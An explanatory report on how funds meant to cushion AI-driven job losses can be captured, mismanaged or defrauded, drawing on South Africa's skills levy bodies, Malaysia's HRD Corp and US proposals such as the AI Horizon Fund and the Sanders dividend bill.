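# Capture and corruption risks in funds meant to cushion AI-driven disruption

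## What transition funds are and what it means to capture one

A transition fund is money that a government or company sets aside to help people through an economic disruption, by training them, compensating them for harm or paying them cash. Many countries already run such funds for laid-off workers or people hurt in accidents. In 2026 politicians in the United States and South Africa proposed new ones for the disruption they expect from artificial intelligence. Worry about losing work to technology is fairly common. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from August in which 27 per cent of respondents feared that technology would soon make their job obsolete.

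The older funds have a mixed record. South Africa has taxed payrolls to pay for training since 2000, and the bodies that spend the money have had repeated scandals over appointments, contracts and missing records. Naidu, a journalist who covers higher education, reports in the opinion article *Budget Blues* that the finance minister expects the levy to bring in 88.2 billion rand over the three-year budget period that began in 2026.

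### Training, compensation and cash

A training fund pays a college, a private provider or an employer to teach someone a skill. The AI Horizon Fund, which Senator Mark Kelly proposed in the US Senate in September 2026, would use a tax on large technology companies to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits.

A compensation fund pays people who have suffered a particular kind of harm, often where suing whoever caused it would be slow or hopeless. South Africa's draft AI policy of April 2026 included an "AI insurance superfund" for people harmed by AI where liability is hard to determine. TechCentral reported that it was modelled on the country's Road Accident Fund. The government withdrew the draft 16 days after publishing it. *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, attributes the withdrawal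 to fictitious sources, which made up at least a tenth of the academic references. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that a new draft is due before cabinet by March 2027.

A cash fund pays people without requiring them to train or prove an injury. It may pay a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no means test or work condition, or dividends from a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that spends its returns on the public. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would give the public half of the largest American AI companies and pay everyone a dividend. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) estimates that the dividend would start at about $1,000 per person.

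What a fund pays for largely determines what it has to check. A training fund buys a service that its own officials rarely see, and most of the proof (attendance registers, timesheets, certificates) comes from the provider who wants the money. A compensation fund has to decide whether the harm happened, how bad it was and whether the claimant falls under the scheme, so it attracts inflated claims. A cash fund has much simpler checks to make, such as whether a person exists, qualifies and has already received this month's payment. The proposals often mix these types. Sanders would spend part of his fund's income on education, health care and housing, and that part would need the same supervision as any spending programme, however simple the dividend is to check.

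### Who handles the money in South Africa

Employers pay the training levy to the national tax service, the South African Revenue Service. The law assigns most of it to 21 Sector Education and Training Authorities (SETAs), public bodies that each cover one sector of the economy, such as construction or chemicals. It assigns a smaller share to the National Skills Fund (NSF), for national priorities and unemployed people. Each SETA returns some of its money to employers by formula, as a mandatory grant, once they file their training plans and reports. It also gives discretionary grants to projects it chooses. Each SETA's board, its legal "accounting authority", is responsible for its money. The minister of higher education and training, Buti Manamela, appoints the boards and can put an administrator in charge of a failing SETA. His predecessor lost her post in 2025 after a dispute over appointments.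 The Auditor-General, whose independence the constitution protects, audits the SETAs and the NSF every year. The Special Investigating Unit (SIU) investigates corruption and sues to recover money, but it can start only after the president issues a proclamation for the specific matter. The National Prosecuting Authority handles criminal charges.

Employers pay the levy and claim grants from it, and their associations nominate people to the boards that award the grants. Employers' involvement makes sense because they know which skills they lack, but it also means that some board members have an interest in where the money goes.

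### Telling corruption from capture and from incompetence

Corruption is the abuse of an entrusted position for private gain, as when an official takes a kickback for approving an invoice. It consists of individual acts, which an investigator may be able to prove one at a time. Capture is a condition of the whole fund, in which a group has lasting control of the fund's decisions and steers them to its own benefit, whether or not anyone breaks a law. One common way to gain and keep that control is patronage, the giving of posts, contracts or benefits in return for political loyalty. Leakage is the share of a fund's money that does not reach the people or purposes the fund exists for. Measuring leakage does not establish its cause, which may be incompetence, with nobody intending to profit.

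Manamela described something like capture in July 2026, when he told newly appointed SETA board members not to use their seats to "chase contracts, appointments, or the interests of those who nominated ..." (*Manamela calls for governance reset at SETAs*, 2026, from SAnews, the government's news agency). Two months later his own department was arguing with the Auditor-General over how board members were appointed. The department said that where the framework does not prescribe a process, nobody can call the result non-compliance (SAnews, *Department engages Auditor-General on SETA board appointments*, 2026). The audit was still open then. The department may well be right about the law, but its argument does not rule out capture, because a group that controls a fund can benefit greatly from a gap in the rules.

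A hypothetical case shows how these terms differ. Suppose a SETA gives a training grant to a firm whose owner is an ally of the ruling party. The firm is competent, the competition was open, the paperwork is complete and the training is good. Hardly any money has leaked, and an auditor would find nothing to report. Whether the grant is patronage depends on why the firm won, which can't be determined from the paperwork. If loyalty decided it, the grant was patronage even though the training was good, and another firm lost a grant it deserved. One award isn't enough to tell, but if allies kept winning for years, far more often than the quality and price of their bids would predict, that would be evidence of capture.

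Suppose a provider ran a course as promised and then lost a timesheet. The learners got what the fund paid for, so there is no leakage, only poor record-keeping by the provider and perhaps a careless payment by the SETA. But an auditor can't easily tell a lost timesheet from one that never existed because nobody came. In April 2026, for example, South African members of parliament questioned the SETA for education and training about R637 million in its Auditor-General's findings. Parliament of South Africa (2026) recorded the committee's concern that the SETA had not produced adequate documents for its discretionary grants, and the SETA's insistence that no funds were missing. The SETA may be right, but without those documents somebody would have to trace the learners and ask them to find out.

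An invented learner is a ghost beneficiary, the term for a recipient on the books who is invented, dead, duplicated or ineligible. Every rand paid for her training has leaked, and the provider who made her up has committed fraud. The fund official who approved the claim may be corrupt and have taken a cut, or may have been negligent and never checked her name against an identity number.

Last, a fund can fail to deliver, leaving much of its money unspent at the end of the year. The money has been neither stolen nor leaked, since the fund can still spend it properly, but people who needed training went without. The cause might be slow procurement, a shortage of decent providers, or officials too afraid of the auditor to approve anything. Failure to deliver can hurt beneficiaries as much as theft does, but it is not evidence of theft. The Auditor-General of South Africa's *Briefing document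 on the audit outcomes of the National Skills Fund (NSF)* (2024) reports that, by the fund's own count, 3,917 people completed NSF-funded education and training in the year to March 2023, against a target of 31,690, and that even this count did not match what the auditors found.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Prosecution, for example, does little to reduce a backlog, and better records will not stop patronage.

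### Why irregular expenditure does not measure theft

News reports about South African public money usually lead with irregular expenditure, which is spending that broke a rule. National and provincial government ran up at least R407 billion of it between 2018 and 2024, according to GroundUp's *A look at government’s wasted billions*. An official may have skipped competitive bidding or managed a contract improperly, for example, but the government may still have received everything it paid for.

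Irregular expenditure peaked at R177 billion in 2020. The largest single item, R77.5 billion, came from the National Student Financial Aid Scheme, which pays students' fees and allowances. This spending was irregular because the scheme had not sufficiently consulted the minister of higher education. That is a real failing, but not evidence that the money went missing.

So the figure overstates theft, but it can also miss theft, because a careful thief follows the procurement rules and files complete papers. It also leaves out some spending that should be counted. When Kimi Makwetu, then Auditor-General, reported R62 billion of irregular expenditure in 2019, he warned that the true amount could be higher. About 34 per cent of the bodies he audited had either disclosed an incomplete amount or admitted that they did not know the full one, according to Engineering News' *SA govt's irregular expenditure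 soars to R62bn, material losses at R2.8bn*, and he could not audit contracts worth R2.33 billion because information was missing.

Two narrower categories come closer to actual loss. Fruitless and wasteful expenditure, money for which the government got little or no value, came to R10.3 billion over the same years as the R407 billion. GroundUp thinks, with good reason, that the real losses are probably much higher. Its reporters uncovered the theft of hundreds of millions of rands of lottery money that appears in none of the Auditor-General's reports. The other category is the material irregularity, a breach that has caused or is likely to cause serious loss or harm. It can be fraud, theft or an ordinary failure to follow the law. According to the South African Government's *Auditor-General Kimi Makwetu calls on government leaders to take urgent action*, auditors began looking for these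 in 2018–19 at only 16 national and provincial bodies, so early counts partly reflect where they looked.

There is no official total of what corruption has cost in training money. Naidu points out that the Auditor-General publishes no consolidated figure, and her office probably could not produce one, because auditors test whether a body kept its accounts properly and followed the rules. To call a loss corrupt, somebody has to establish who gained and what they knew, which takes an investigation and usually a court, often years later. The figure that circulates in public debate, R21 billion of skills funding wasted each year, comes from the Organisation Undoing Tax Abuse, a campaign group. Naidu describes it as advocacy analysis based on long patterns of poor performance and bad audits. Projected levy income is about R29 billion a year, so if all the waste came out of the levy, more than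 two-thirds of the money would be wasted. That is conceivable if waste includes courses that lead to no job, but nothing supports the figure as an estimate of theft.

### What "weak capacity" means

South Africa's Auditor-General reports on government finances in public, by name and in detail. The country therefore does not fit the common explanation of corruption in poorer countries, which blames weak state capacity. SAnews' *Government urged to strengthen accountability* (2026) reports that she covered 417 national and provincial bodies for 2024–25 and gave 151 of them clean audits; the other 266 manage 88 per cent of the spending budget. A change in the law also lets her order binding remedial action if officials ignore her recommendations on a material irregularity. If they ignore that too, she can issue a certificate of debt, which makes the responsible officials liable for the loss.

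The follow-up to a finding is much less impressive, even in a simple case with a known supplier and contract. The NSF paid a provider to train 1,000 people as security officers, and paid extra for modules whose content the course already included. The Auditor-General notified the NSF's accounting authority of this in August 2021. She later gave it until December 2022 to work out the loss and start recovering it, found the investigation that followed inadequate, and agreed to an extension until October 2023. The NSF responded in late November 2023. In February 2024, two and a half years after the first notice, her office was still evaluating the evidence.

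Cases that the auditor refers elsewhere also move slowly. By May 2026 the Auditor-General had referred 32 material irregularities from across government to the SIU, which had finished investigating eight. The SIU had recovered a little over R6.3 million (Parliament of South Africa, 2026). The Auditor-General claims that its own process has "prevented or recovered" R2.41 billion in losses. The two amounts are not really comparable, because the larger one includes estimates of losses that never occurred. Still, the gap is consistent with the idea that pressing officials while they are still in their posts and have the files works better than pursuing the money afterwards.

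Tsakani Maluleke, the current Auditor-General, attributes many of the failings to inconsistent implementation and weak accountability rather than a lack of laws or funding. That seems right for most of the system, but perhaps not all of it. The justice department, which handles the SIU's proclamations, told parliament that delays came partly from a shortage of capacity, which is a matter of resources. Stronger intervention has not brought quick results either. Manamela's ministry put the construction and services SETAs under administrators in August 2025. SAnews' *Manamela seeks accountability from SETAs under administration* (2026) reported that both still received qualified audit opinions for 2025–26, meaning their accounts were reliable except in named areas. The administrators had been in charge for only about seven months of that financial year, so this is early evidence.

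"Weak capacity" in South Africa therefore means that the state is good at finding problems but bad at holding anyone accountable for them. Comparisons between countries also need care, because a government that publishes no audits will have fewer recorded scandals even though its funds may be in worse shape.

### Five decisions

Anyone who sets up a transition fund, for AI or otherwise, has to decide five things. The first is where the money comes from. A payroll levy, a tax on AI companies, shares in them and a voluntary gift each give different people a claim to influence, and each can bring in money faster than the fund can spend it well. The second is who nominates, appoints and can remove board members. The third is how the fund awards grants and contracts, and how much of that a formula can do without anyone's discretion. The fourth is how to list the people eligible for individual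 payments and keep fake recipients off the list. The fifth is who audits the fund, who has to act on the auditor's findings, and by what date.

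## Raising the money and holding it safely

A transition fund can get its money from a payroll levy, a tax on profits or AI use, shares in companies, or a one-off windfall. The source affects who has a reason to watch the fund and how much money builds up before the fund is ready to spend it.

### Who pays and who would notice

A payroll levy spreads the cost over many employers, and probably over their workers too, since employers can recover part of it by paying lower wages. Employers have some reason to monitor the fund because they can claim grants from it, but they will mostly watch for their own grants and be less attentive to the money meant for unemployed people. The levy's income is fairly steady in normal times because total wages change slowly. But if AI replaces a lot of workers, payrolls will shrink and the levy will bring in less just as more people need retraining. Collecting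 from so many employers is also hard. At Malaysia's training fund, the Human Resource Development Corporation (HRD Corp), 21,058 employers owed RM205 million (ringgit) in overdue levies, according to Free Malaysia Today's *RM205mil in levies owed to HRD Corp, says A-G’s report* (2024).

A tax on large technology companies, such as Senator Kelly proposes for his AI Horizon Fund, is cheaper to collect because it has few payers, but each is big enough to lobby over the rate and ask for a say in the spending. If the tax falls on profits, revenue will swing from year to year, and a company that reports no profit will owe nothing even while its products replace workers. A tax on AI use would follow the disruption more closely, but someone would have to define a unit of use, and the companies hold most of the records. Payers who get nothing back from the fund have little reason to check the quality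 of the training it pays for, though they do have a reason to publicise waste, since it helps them argue for a lower tax.

Shares cost the taxpayer nothing up front, whether a company donates them or a law like Senator Sanders's bill makes it hand them over. They also gain value if AI companies do well, so the fund would be richest roughly when people need it most. But the income is hard to predict, because a company can go years without paying a dividend and its share price can halve. A government that owns the shares also gains when its own regulators regulate the company lightly. A donor can attach conditions, such as withholding voting rights or forbidding the fund to sell the shares. Misuse could go unnoticed for a long time because taxpayers didn't pay for the shares. A regular dividend to the public would help, since millions of people would notice a missing payment, though probably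 not one that was smaller than it should have been.

A one-off windfall, such as a legal settlement or a single large gift, may arrive before the fund has staff or procedures. No group of payers expects anything in return, and the income does not continue.

### Does easy money make government worse?

Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013), in *The Political Resource Curse*, tested whether extra money worsens government in Brazilian municipalities, where federal transfers rise in steps as population passes fixed thresholds. Towns just above a threshold get more money than towns just below it but are otherwise much alike, so any sharp difference in corruption between them is probably due to the money. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Alves (2020), in *FPM Constitutional Transfers*, gives the sample as 1,202 municipalities.

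Larger transfers led to more corruption and to worse candidates for mayor. Todesco, who summarised an early version of the study for Bocconi University, reports that 10 per cent more money raised local corruption by at least 17 per cent, and that incumbents became more likely to win re-election. The economists revised the study before publishing it in 2013, so the 17 per cent figure is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

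The study's theory depends on what voters can see. A mayor with a larger budget can steal more and still provide the services voters expect, so they keep him in office. The job then attracts more people who want to steal, and the quality of candidates falls. Weaker challengers make it even easier for the mayor to win reelection.

The extra money may still have done some good, because a town can have more corruption and better schools at the same time. A town that stays above a threshold keeps receiving the larger amount, so the study tests the effect of money that local taxpayers do not pay themselves, rather than strictly the effect of windfalls. It is therefore as relevant to a fund financed by donated shares as to one that receives a single cheque. The boards of transition funds rarely face voters, so the part of the mechanism that depends on elections may not apply to them. But people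 who control more money than the public expects them to have can probably still take some of it without anyone feeling the loss.

### Where R100 of South Africa's levy goes

South African employers pay 1 per cent of their wage bill once it passes R500,000 a year. The table shows where R100 of that money goes, using the percentages in Services SETA's *Annual Report 2024* (2026), which covers the year to March 2025.

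| Part of the levy | Amount | Who decides where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| National Skills Fund | R20.00 | The NSF, project by project |
| Mandatory grants | R20.00 | A formula: employers that file their training plans and reports get back 20 per cent of what they paid |
| Discretionary grants | R49.50 | The SETA, project by project |
| SETA administration | R10.50 | The SETA, for salaries and running costs |

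Some guides put administration at 11 per cent. INSETA's *Stakeholder Communication on the Draft SETA Grant Regulations* (2023) shows that this figure comes from draft regulations the minister published for comment in January 2023. The Services SETA accounts for 2024–25 still use 10.5 per cent.

So the formula covers only R20 of every R100. Officials and boards choose who receives the discretionary grants and the NSF's share, which together make up R69.50.

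In practice they choose the recipients of a larger share, because many employers never claim their mandatory grants. Services SETA, which serves businesses from hairdressers to funeral parlours, had about R260 million left over from mandatory grants in 2024–25, roughly half of what the 20 per cent share had brought in. It moved R116 million of this to its discretionary reserve and R144 million to its administration reserve, where running costs had exceeded the 10.5 per cent allowance. A SETA can therefore gain when employers fail to claim. Nothing suggests that Services SETA makes claiming difficult on purpose, and the number of employers filing the paperwork rose slightly, from 3,925 in 2020 to 4,139 in 2025. Still, a designer should avoid giving a fund an incentive to discourage claims.

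Employers also receive much of the discretionary money. merSETA's *DGYR26 Discretionary Grant Allocations Communique* (2025) shows how the SETA for manufacturing and engineering allocated just over R1.2 billion for 2026. Employers that pay the levy got R927 million, and public technical colleges got R220 million. Large employers, those with at least 150 staff, received R678 million, more than half of the total. The companies with most influence in an employers' association therefore also have a lot to gain from a SETA's choices, although this allocation may be sensible, since apprentices have to train in a workshop.

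### The employers' own interest

Employers used to get half of their levy back as a mandatory grant. The government then issued regulations that cut the grant to 20 per cent and made SETAs hand their unspent money to the NSF. Business Unity South Africa, the main employers' federation, challenged the regulations in court. According to Engineering News' *Seta grant regulations declared invalid*, the Labour Court set them aside with effect from March 2016, partly because the minister had not consulted the National Skills Authority, an advisory body, as the law required. Despite the ruling, Services SETA was still using 20 per cent nine years later.

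Both sides had a case. Money returned to employers by formula is hard to divert to political allies, and the cut moved 30 per cent of the levy from that formula to somebody's discretion. But an employer that gets half its levy back may be recovering the cost of training it would have done anyway, while people without jobs get nothing from that half.

Employers would also gain from a lower levy however well a SETA spends the money, so their complaints of waste need checking against audits and completion figures, just as a SETA's claims of success do. A fund could still ask employers to judge course quality while leaving the levy rate to the legislature.

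### When money arrives faster than good projects

The levy comes in every month whether or not the fund has anything sensible to spend it on, but a sound training project takes much longer than that to prepare. Somebody has to write a proposal, the fund has to check the provider and sign a contract, and the provider has to find learners and reach its first milestone before it can claim the next payment. If these steps keep spending below the levy income, the fund's balance grows.

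This happened at the NSF. In 2023–24 it spent R1.78 billion on skills development out of a planned R4.9 billion, which the higher education department blamed on slow approvals and contracting, as Inside Education reports. Against its whole budget it underspent by R3.7 billion. The following year it spent R4.6 billion of R5.8 billion, according to Daily Maverick's *PetroSA’s R3.5bn ‘raid’ on student funding*, leaving another R1.2 billion unspent, partly because approved projects had missed their milestones. (Early figures for such funds can be well off. National Treasury's *Public Entities Quarterly Reporting* had put the NSF's spending for that second year at R6.05 billion.)

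Members of parliament were angry about the delays. Parliament of South Africa (2025) recorded the higher education committee's view that the NSF, in its current state, could not meaningfully help close the country's skills gap, and gave the R3.7 billion as a main reason. The fund's acting chief executive told the committee that she was short of staff, with about 40 per cent of posts vacant, and that more complex due diligence had made it harder to get money out. The fund's answer was to approve "fewer but larger programmes". It plans to spend R34 billion over five years, an average of R6.8 billion a year, which is nearly 50 per cent more than it spent in 2024–25.

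Larger programmes save work, since one contract for 5,000 learners needs fewer signatures than fifty contracts for 100 each. But fewer providers can deliver at that scale, so there is less competition, and the fund loses far more if it picks the wrong one. Large contracts also attract people with connections. In May 2024, officials of South Africa's National Skills Fund showed interest in a proposal for a R3.5 billion grant to the state oil company PetroSA, about twice what the fund had spent on all its training the year before, though it never funded the proposal.

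It is harder to tell whether the pressure to spend has weakened the NSF's checks. The fund's chief financial officer told parliament that a single assistant director sometimes did work that should have gone through several levels of review. He blamed vacancies and manual systems, which would cause problems even without pressure to spend faster. And if due diligence really has become more complex, some checks have become stricter, and part of the underspending comes from greater care after earlier scandals. The fall in underspending from R3.7 billion to R1.2 billion could therefore be good or bad. To find out, the fund would have to do a tracer study, which asks former learners whether they found work. It had not done one for two years, according to *NSF 2024/25 Annual Report; NSFAS 2023/24 Annual Report; Audit Outcomes* (Wilse-Samson, 2026), a summary of a committee meeting.

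Officials have a reason to approve spending quickly, because blame for underspending comes sooner than blame for improper payments. Molefe (2025), in *SIU investigation targets mismanagement of crucial skills fund*, reports that the committee criticised the NSF both for leaving R3.7 billion unspent and for paying Medirwe Investments without following the required procedures. Underspending shows up in the next annual report. The SIU's investigation of improper payments, which the president authorised in 2025, goes back to January 2013, and many of the people who approved those payments have probably moved on.

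The SETAs have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Services SETA budgeted R1.82 billion for grants and projects in 2024–25 but spent R1.10 billion. It had planned a small deficit and ended with a surplus of R886 million. The two rounds of applications its board had approved both ran late, and errors in the computer system delayed the awards. The chairperson reported that enrolments rose from 16,891 to 28,060 that year while the throughput rate, a measure of how many learners finish, fell by 80 per cent. Some of that fall may be because new learners need a year or more to finish, but it is also much easier to raise enrolment quickly than to raise the number who finish.

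Services SETA was under an administrator for most of 2025–26. Its spending rose to about R1.9 billion that year, but its income also rose, to R2.5 billion, leaving another surplus, of R562 million. SAnews reports that Manamela told parliament that unspent money is no achievement if learners go untrained and bursaries unpaid. He was right to mention bursaries, because a student whose bursary comes late may be unable to register, even if the fund is run honestly.

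A large balance is not always idle, however. *MERSETA and the Construction SETA (CETA) 2024/25 annual reports* (Wilse-Samson, 2026) summarises a hearing at which members of parliament criticised merSETA for holding R5.3 billion in reserves while not fully carrying out its mandate. A SETA may already have committed some of its reserves to contracts that run for several years, which it could not honour if it spent its whole balance every financial year. Outside observers need a reliable list of these commitments to judge how much of the balance is idle, and sometimes there isn't one. At the same hearing, members heard that the construction SETA lacked audit evidence for R2.7 billion of its discretionary grant commitments, so nobody can tell how much of its money is committed until someone produces the contracts.

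### Investing the balance: HRD Corp in Malaysia

If a fund holds a balance for years, somebody has to decide where to keep it, and that decision can be worth a lot of money to banks, brokers and sellers of property. In July 2024 Malaysia's auditor-general and parliamentary Public Accounts Committee both criticised how HRD Corp had made such decisions.

Malaysian employers pay HRD Corp a levy that they can use to train their staff. An employer that does not use its money within two years forfeits it to a common pool, according to The Star's *A-G’s Report* (2024). Parliament's Public Accounts Committee thought two years was too short for small and medium-sized firms. HRD Corp had put RM3.77 billion of levies into investments with a market value of RM3.84 billion in March 2024, as Newswav's *Make HRD Corp a statutory body, PAC tells HR Ministry* reports. About half was in cash, 14 per cent in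 shares and related derivatives, and most of the rest in bonds and other funds. The committee objected that some of the investments were high-risk, and it found HRD Corp's methods of buying property suspicious.

HRD Corp had a fairly good defence on risk. In a written reply to the audit, described in Free Malaysia Today's *A-G’s report paints incomplete picture of HRD Corp’s investments, according to document* (2024), it said that about 84 per cent of the money was in low-risk investments. The auditors had highlighted paper losses of RM49 million, but HRD Corp pointed out that there were also paper profits of RM119 million, so the investments were ahead by about RM69 million overall at the end of 2023.

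The finding on supervision is more serious, and making a profit does not resolve it. The investment panel did not report its activities to the board of directors, so the board could not monitor them. According to The Vibes (2024), management justified this by saying that the panel's chairman also sat on the board. One member's knowledge of the investments is a poor substitute for a report that the whole board can question, especially if that member approved them. The law also required a central bank representative on the panel, but there had been none since 2017, so the panel lacked its most obvious independent expert for about seven years.

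The human resources ministry reported the matter to the Malaysian Anti-Corruption Commission, which cleared HRD Corp's management in December 2024, finding no offence under the anti-corruption law. Free Malaysia Today's *RM2.3bil in levies collected by HRD Corp last year, Dewan told* (2025) also reports that HRD Corp collected RM2.3 billion in levies in 2024, so the scandal did not interrupt its income. The clearance counts in the managers' favour, but it concerns only crimes. A board that cannot see how managers invest RM3.8 billion has a problem even if they are all honest. The committee wanted the government to turn HRD Corp into a statutory body, which would presumably bring it under closer public control.

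South African SETAs take fewer risks with their balances. Services SETA keeps its surplus with the central bank, the South African Reserve Bank, and had R4.1 billion in cash in March 2025. It earned R281 million in interest that year, or nearly 8 per cent of its average balance. The NSF has been less careful with the money it sends to training providers. Molefe reports that the committee criticised it for paying this money into ordinary business accounts rather than the interest-bearing accounts meant for it.

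Few places are better than a central bank deposit for money that a fund expects to spend within a few years, because nobody has to choose investments. A fund that holds shares in AI companies cannot avoid the risk this way. Keeping the shares leaves it dependent on a handful of companies. If it sells them to diversify, it needs people to choose the new investments, and its board needs the reporting that HRD Corp's board did not get.

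### Rules for letting the money out

Governments have several ways to limit what a fund's managers can do with a large balance, and each has costs.

Earmarking ties money to a purpose by law, which gives outsiders clear grounds to object when it is spent on something else. It also keeps money flowing to that purpose whether or not the fund can use it well, which is how the NSF's balance grew. Narrow earmarks create a further problem when nobody knows which jobs will disappear. merSETA's *SETA Grant Regulations 2022* (2023) shows that the South African draft of 2023 would have sent 70 per cent of what are now discretionary grants to priority occupations and split the rest between short courses and preparation for work. If AI changed the demand for those occupations, the SETAs would have to keep paying for the wrong courses until the minister changed the list. For an AI fund, it seems better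 for the law to fix the broad purpose and leave the shares to a plan the fund must publish and can revise each year.

A cap can apply to the fund's total spending, the size of a single grant or overheads. Limiting how fast total spending can grow gives a new fund time to hire staff and test its procedures on small grants. But people who lose their jobs in the first years may get no help, and the fund's balance grows in the meantime. Caps on overheads are popular but can do harm. According to Acts Online, South African rules allow at most 7.5 per cent of a discretionary grant to be spent on administration and project management, which stops a middleman from keeping a third of the money. Extending such a cap to the fund's own inspectors would be a false economy, particularly at a fund like the NSF, where two-fifths of posts are empty.

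A fund could also automatically refund unspent money to whoever paid it in. Payers would have a reason to watch the balance, and managers could not build up a large pool. But payers would profit whenever the fund was slow to spend. In South Africa, a refund would reward employers' associations for using their board nominees to block projects. It would also take money from the people it was meant for, most of whom have no association to speak for them. HRD Corp's two-year limit creates the opposite incentive. The fund keeps what employers fail to use, so it gains from making claims difficult. A compromise is to carry the surplus forward and lower next year's levy a little. This gives less to any one payer, though it would still please employers who want the levy cut.

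South Africa requires SETAs to give uncommitted money to the National Treasury at the end of the financial year, 31 March, unless they get permission to keep it. Services SETA counts written contracts with training providers as commitments, so a SETA can protect its balance by signing contracts before that date. This is reasonable when the projects are ready, but the rule also encourages SETAs to rush the approval of projects that aren't. Letting a fund keep its money for, say, three years with a published spending plan would reduce the rush, but could also excuse a slow fund for that long.

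For a fund that holds shares or receives a large windfall, the most useful tool is probably a withdrawal rule, which limits what the fund can take out each year to a fixed percentage of its value. Suppose a fund has held steady at 100 billion and may spend 4 per cent of its average value over the past five years, or 4 billion a year. If share prices then fall by 40 per cent, the five-year average falls only to 92 billion and spending drops to about 3.7 billion, so the programmes can carry on. The rule also slows the rise in spending when prices soar, so the fund does not suddenly have to find projects for a huge new sum, and nobody can spend the whole windfall before an election.

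The main objection to a withdrawal limit is that disruption can come suddenly. If AI put a million people out of work in two years, a fund with 100 billion in the bank and permission to spend only 4 billion would look absurd, and politicians would be right to want more. The law can allow larger withdrawals when, for example, the unemployment rate published by an independent statistics office passes a set level. That leaves less room for argument than a power to spend more in an "emergency", which a minister could declare at a convenient moment. But unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and the rate does not count people who lose a good job and find a worse one. A legislature can also repeal the rule when it becomes inconvenient. Until it does, the board has to refuse requests that break the rule, including some from the politicians who appointed it.

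## Choosing who controls the fund

A board can refuse a politician's request more easily if that politician has little say over who sits on it. In South Africa, the minister of higher education appoints every member of every SETA board, but must choose most of them from other people's nominees.

### How a SETA board gets its members

A full board has 15 members. The current text of LawLibrary's *Skills Development Act, 1998* (1998) allows up to six from unions and six from employers. Two more can come from a government department, a professional body, a bargaining council (where unions and employers negotiate wages) or a community organisation. The last member is the chairperson, who votes only to break a tie. Government has no guaranteed seat, but a department that is an employer in the sector can also compete for one of the employers' seats.

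| Decision | Who proposes names | What the minister is free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Union and employer seats (12) | Unions and employers' associations in the sector | Which nominees to appoint, if there are more names than seats |
| Other seats (2) | Departments, professional bodies, bargaining councils, community organisations | Which kind of organisation gets a seat, and which nominee |
| Chairperson | Interested parties in the sector, after a public notice | Nearly everything, after consulting the National Skills Authority |
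| Chief executive | The board, which submits three names | Which of the three to appoint |
| Removing a member | The board | Whether to act on the board's recommendation |

The minister has the most freedom in choosing a SETA's chairperson. He must consult the National Skills Authority, the advisory body, but does not need its agreement. He also appoints the Authority's own chairperson and its 24 other voting members, nine of them without outside nominations. A SETA's chairperson rarely votes but still matters, because members declare conflicts of interest to whoever chairs the meeting. Under the standard SETA constitution, which Acts Online publishes, the chairperson also refers allegations of misconduct by members to the minister.

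The Act bars the SETA's employees and people convicted of dishonesty from the board. It says the board as a whole should have a mix of knowledge, skills and experience, but it sets no minimum qualification for members and does not exclude party officials or politicians' relatives. Union nominations do not fully protect against party influence either, because the largest union federation, Cosatu, is a formal ally of the African National Congress (ANC), the biggest party in government.

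Members serve five-year terms, and no more than a third of a board can be reappointed from the previous one. That limit makes it harder for a group to stay on a board permanently. But the boards' terms have been expiring together, so one minister can fill up to 315 seats at once. If a third of the seats were filled every second year, a minister would need to stay in office much longer to pack the boards.

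### The panel that never met

By mid-May 2025 Nobuhle Nkabane, then minister of higher education, had named chairpersons for the 21 SETAs. Goni's *Nkabane reveals names of panellists who oversaw controversial Seta board appointments* lists several with ties to the ANC. They included Buyambo Mantashe, whose father is the minister of mineral resources; Nomusa Dube-Ncube, a former provincial premier; and Mike Mabuyakhulu, a former deputy chairperson of the party in the same province. Nkabane withdrew the appointments after a public outcry.

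Nkabane still defended the way she had made the appointments. On 30 May she told parliament's higher education committee that a panel had assessed 573 nominations and that political affiliation had played no part (Parliament of South Africa, 2025). The committee's chairperson, Tebogo Letsie, replied that she could not reverse the appointments and still call the process flawless. His argument isn't quite right, because a minister can withdraw a lawful appointment just to calm the public. But Nkabane also refused to explain how the process had worked, which left little reason to trust her assurance.

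In June she named the panel's five members. The chairperson was supposed to be Terry Motau, a senior advocate known for investigating a bank collapse, but he then said that he had never been formally appointed. The other four were her adviser Asisipho Solani, her chief of staff and two officials from her department, so most of the "independent" panel worked for her.

President Cyril Ramaphosa dismissed Nkabane on 21 July, a day before she was due to appear before the committee again. Daily Maverick's *Fired minister Nkabane’s Seta panel existed in name only, MPs conclude* (2025) reports that at that meeting the chief of staff and both officials denied any part in choosing the chairpersons. One of them, the panel's supposed secretary, said she was responsible for arranging its meetings but had never arranged any. Only Solani said he had taken part. Letsie read out a letter alleging that Solani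 had offered its writer a reward, and threatened her job, to get her to let her name go on the list of panellists. Solani disputed the letter and said its writer did not work for the department. Letsie concluded that there had been no independent panel, though perhaps an intention to have one.

Parliament's higher education committee recorded its view that Nkabane had "wilfully misled Parliament". The ethics committee was more cautious about what she knew. In March 2026 it found that she had failed to exercise due care because she left Solani to appoint the panel and did not check that he had. It recommended a reprimand and an apology in the National Assembly (Parliament of South Africa, 2026), treating her dismissal as a mitigating factor.

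Nkabane accepts that she was careless. She told Daily Maverick that she had intended to set up a proper panel, but relied on the people she had delegated the work to and missed early signs that it was going wrong. She took "full and unreserved responsibility". Earlier she had denied lying to parliament and said she had documents to prove she had not. The ethics committee's chairperson said its statement did not use the word "lie", but its full report made clear she was hiding facts. A police investigation was still open that month.

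Her account may be true, but if she never checked whether the panel had met, she had no basis for telling the committee in May 2025 that the panel had assessed 573 people. Her account also leaves open who chose the chairpersons. The ethics committee wanted her to apologise for, among other things, allowing Solani to "control and manipulate" the appointments, which suggests that Solani, who had no legal power over the boards, had a great deal of power in practice.

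The law did not require a panel. Nkabane could have picked the chairpersons herself after consulting the National Skills Authority, and the panel mainly served to make the choice look independent. Because no rule governed it, nobody had to publish its members, minutes or scores. The selections look like patronage, though nobody has proved why each person was chosen, and they were withdrawn before any of the chosen could misuse a SETA's money. Ramaphosa made Dube-Ncube deputy minister in the same department on the day he replaced Nkabane. Dube-Ncube may well have been qualified for either job, but a party can usually find another post for someone it wants to reward.

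### Appointing first and checking later

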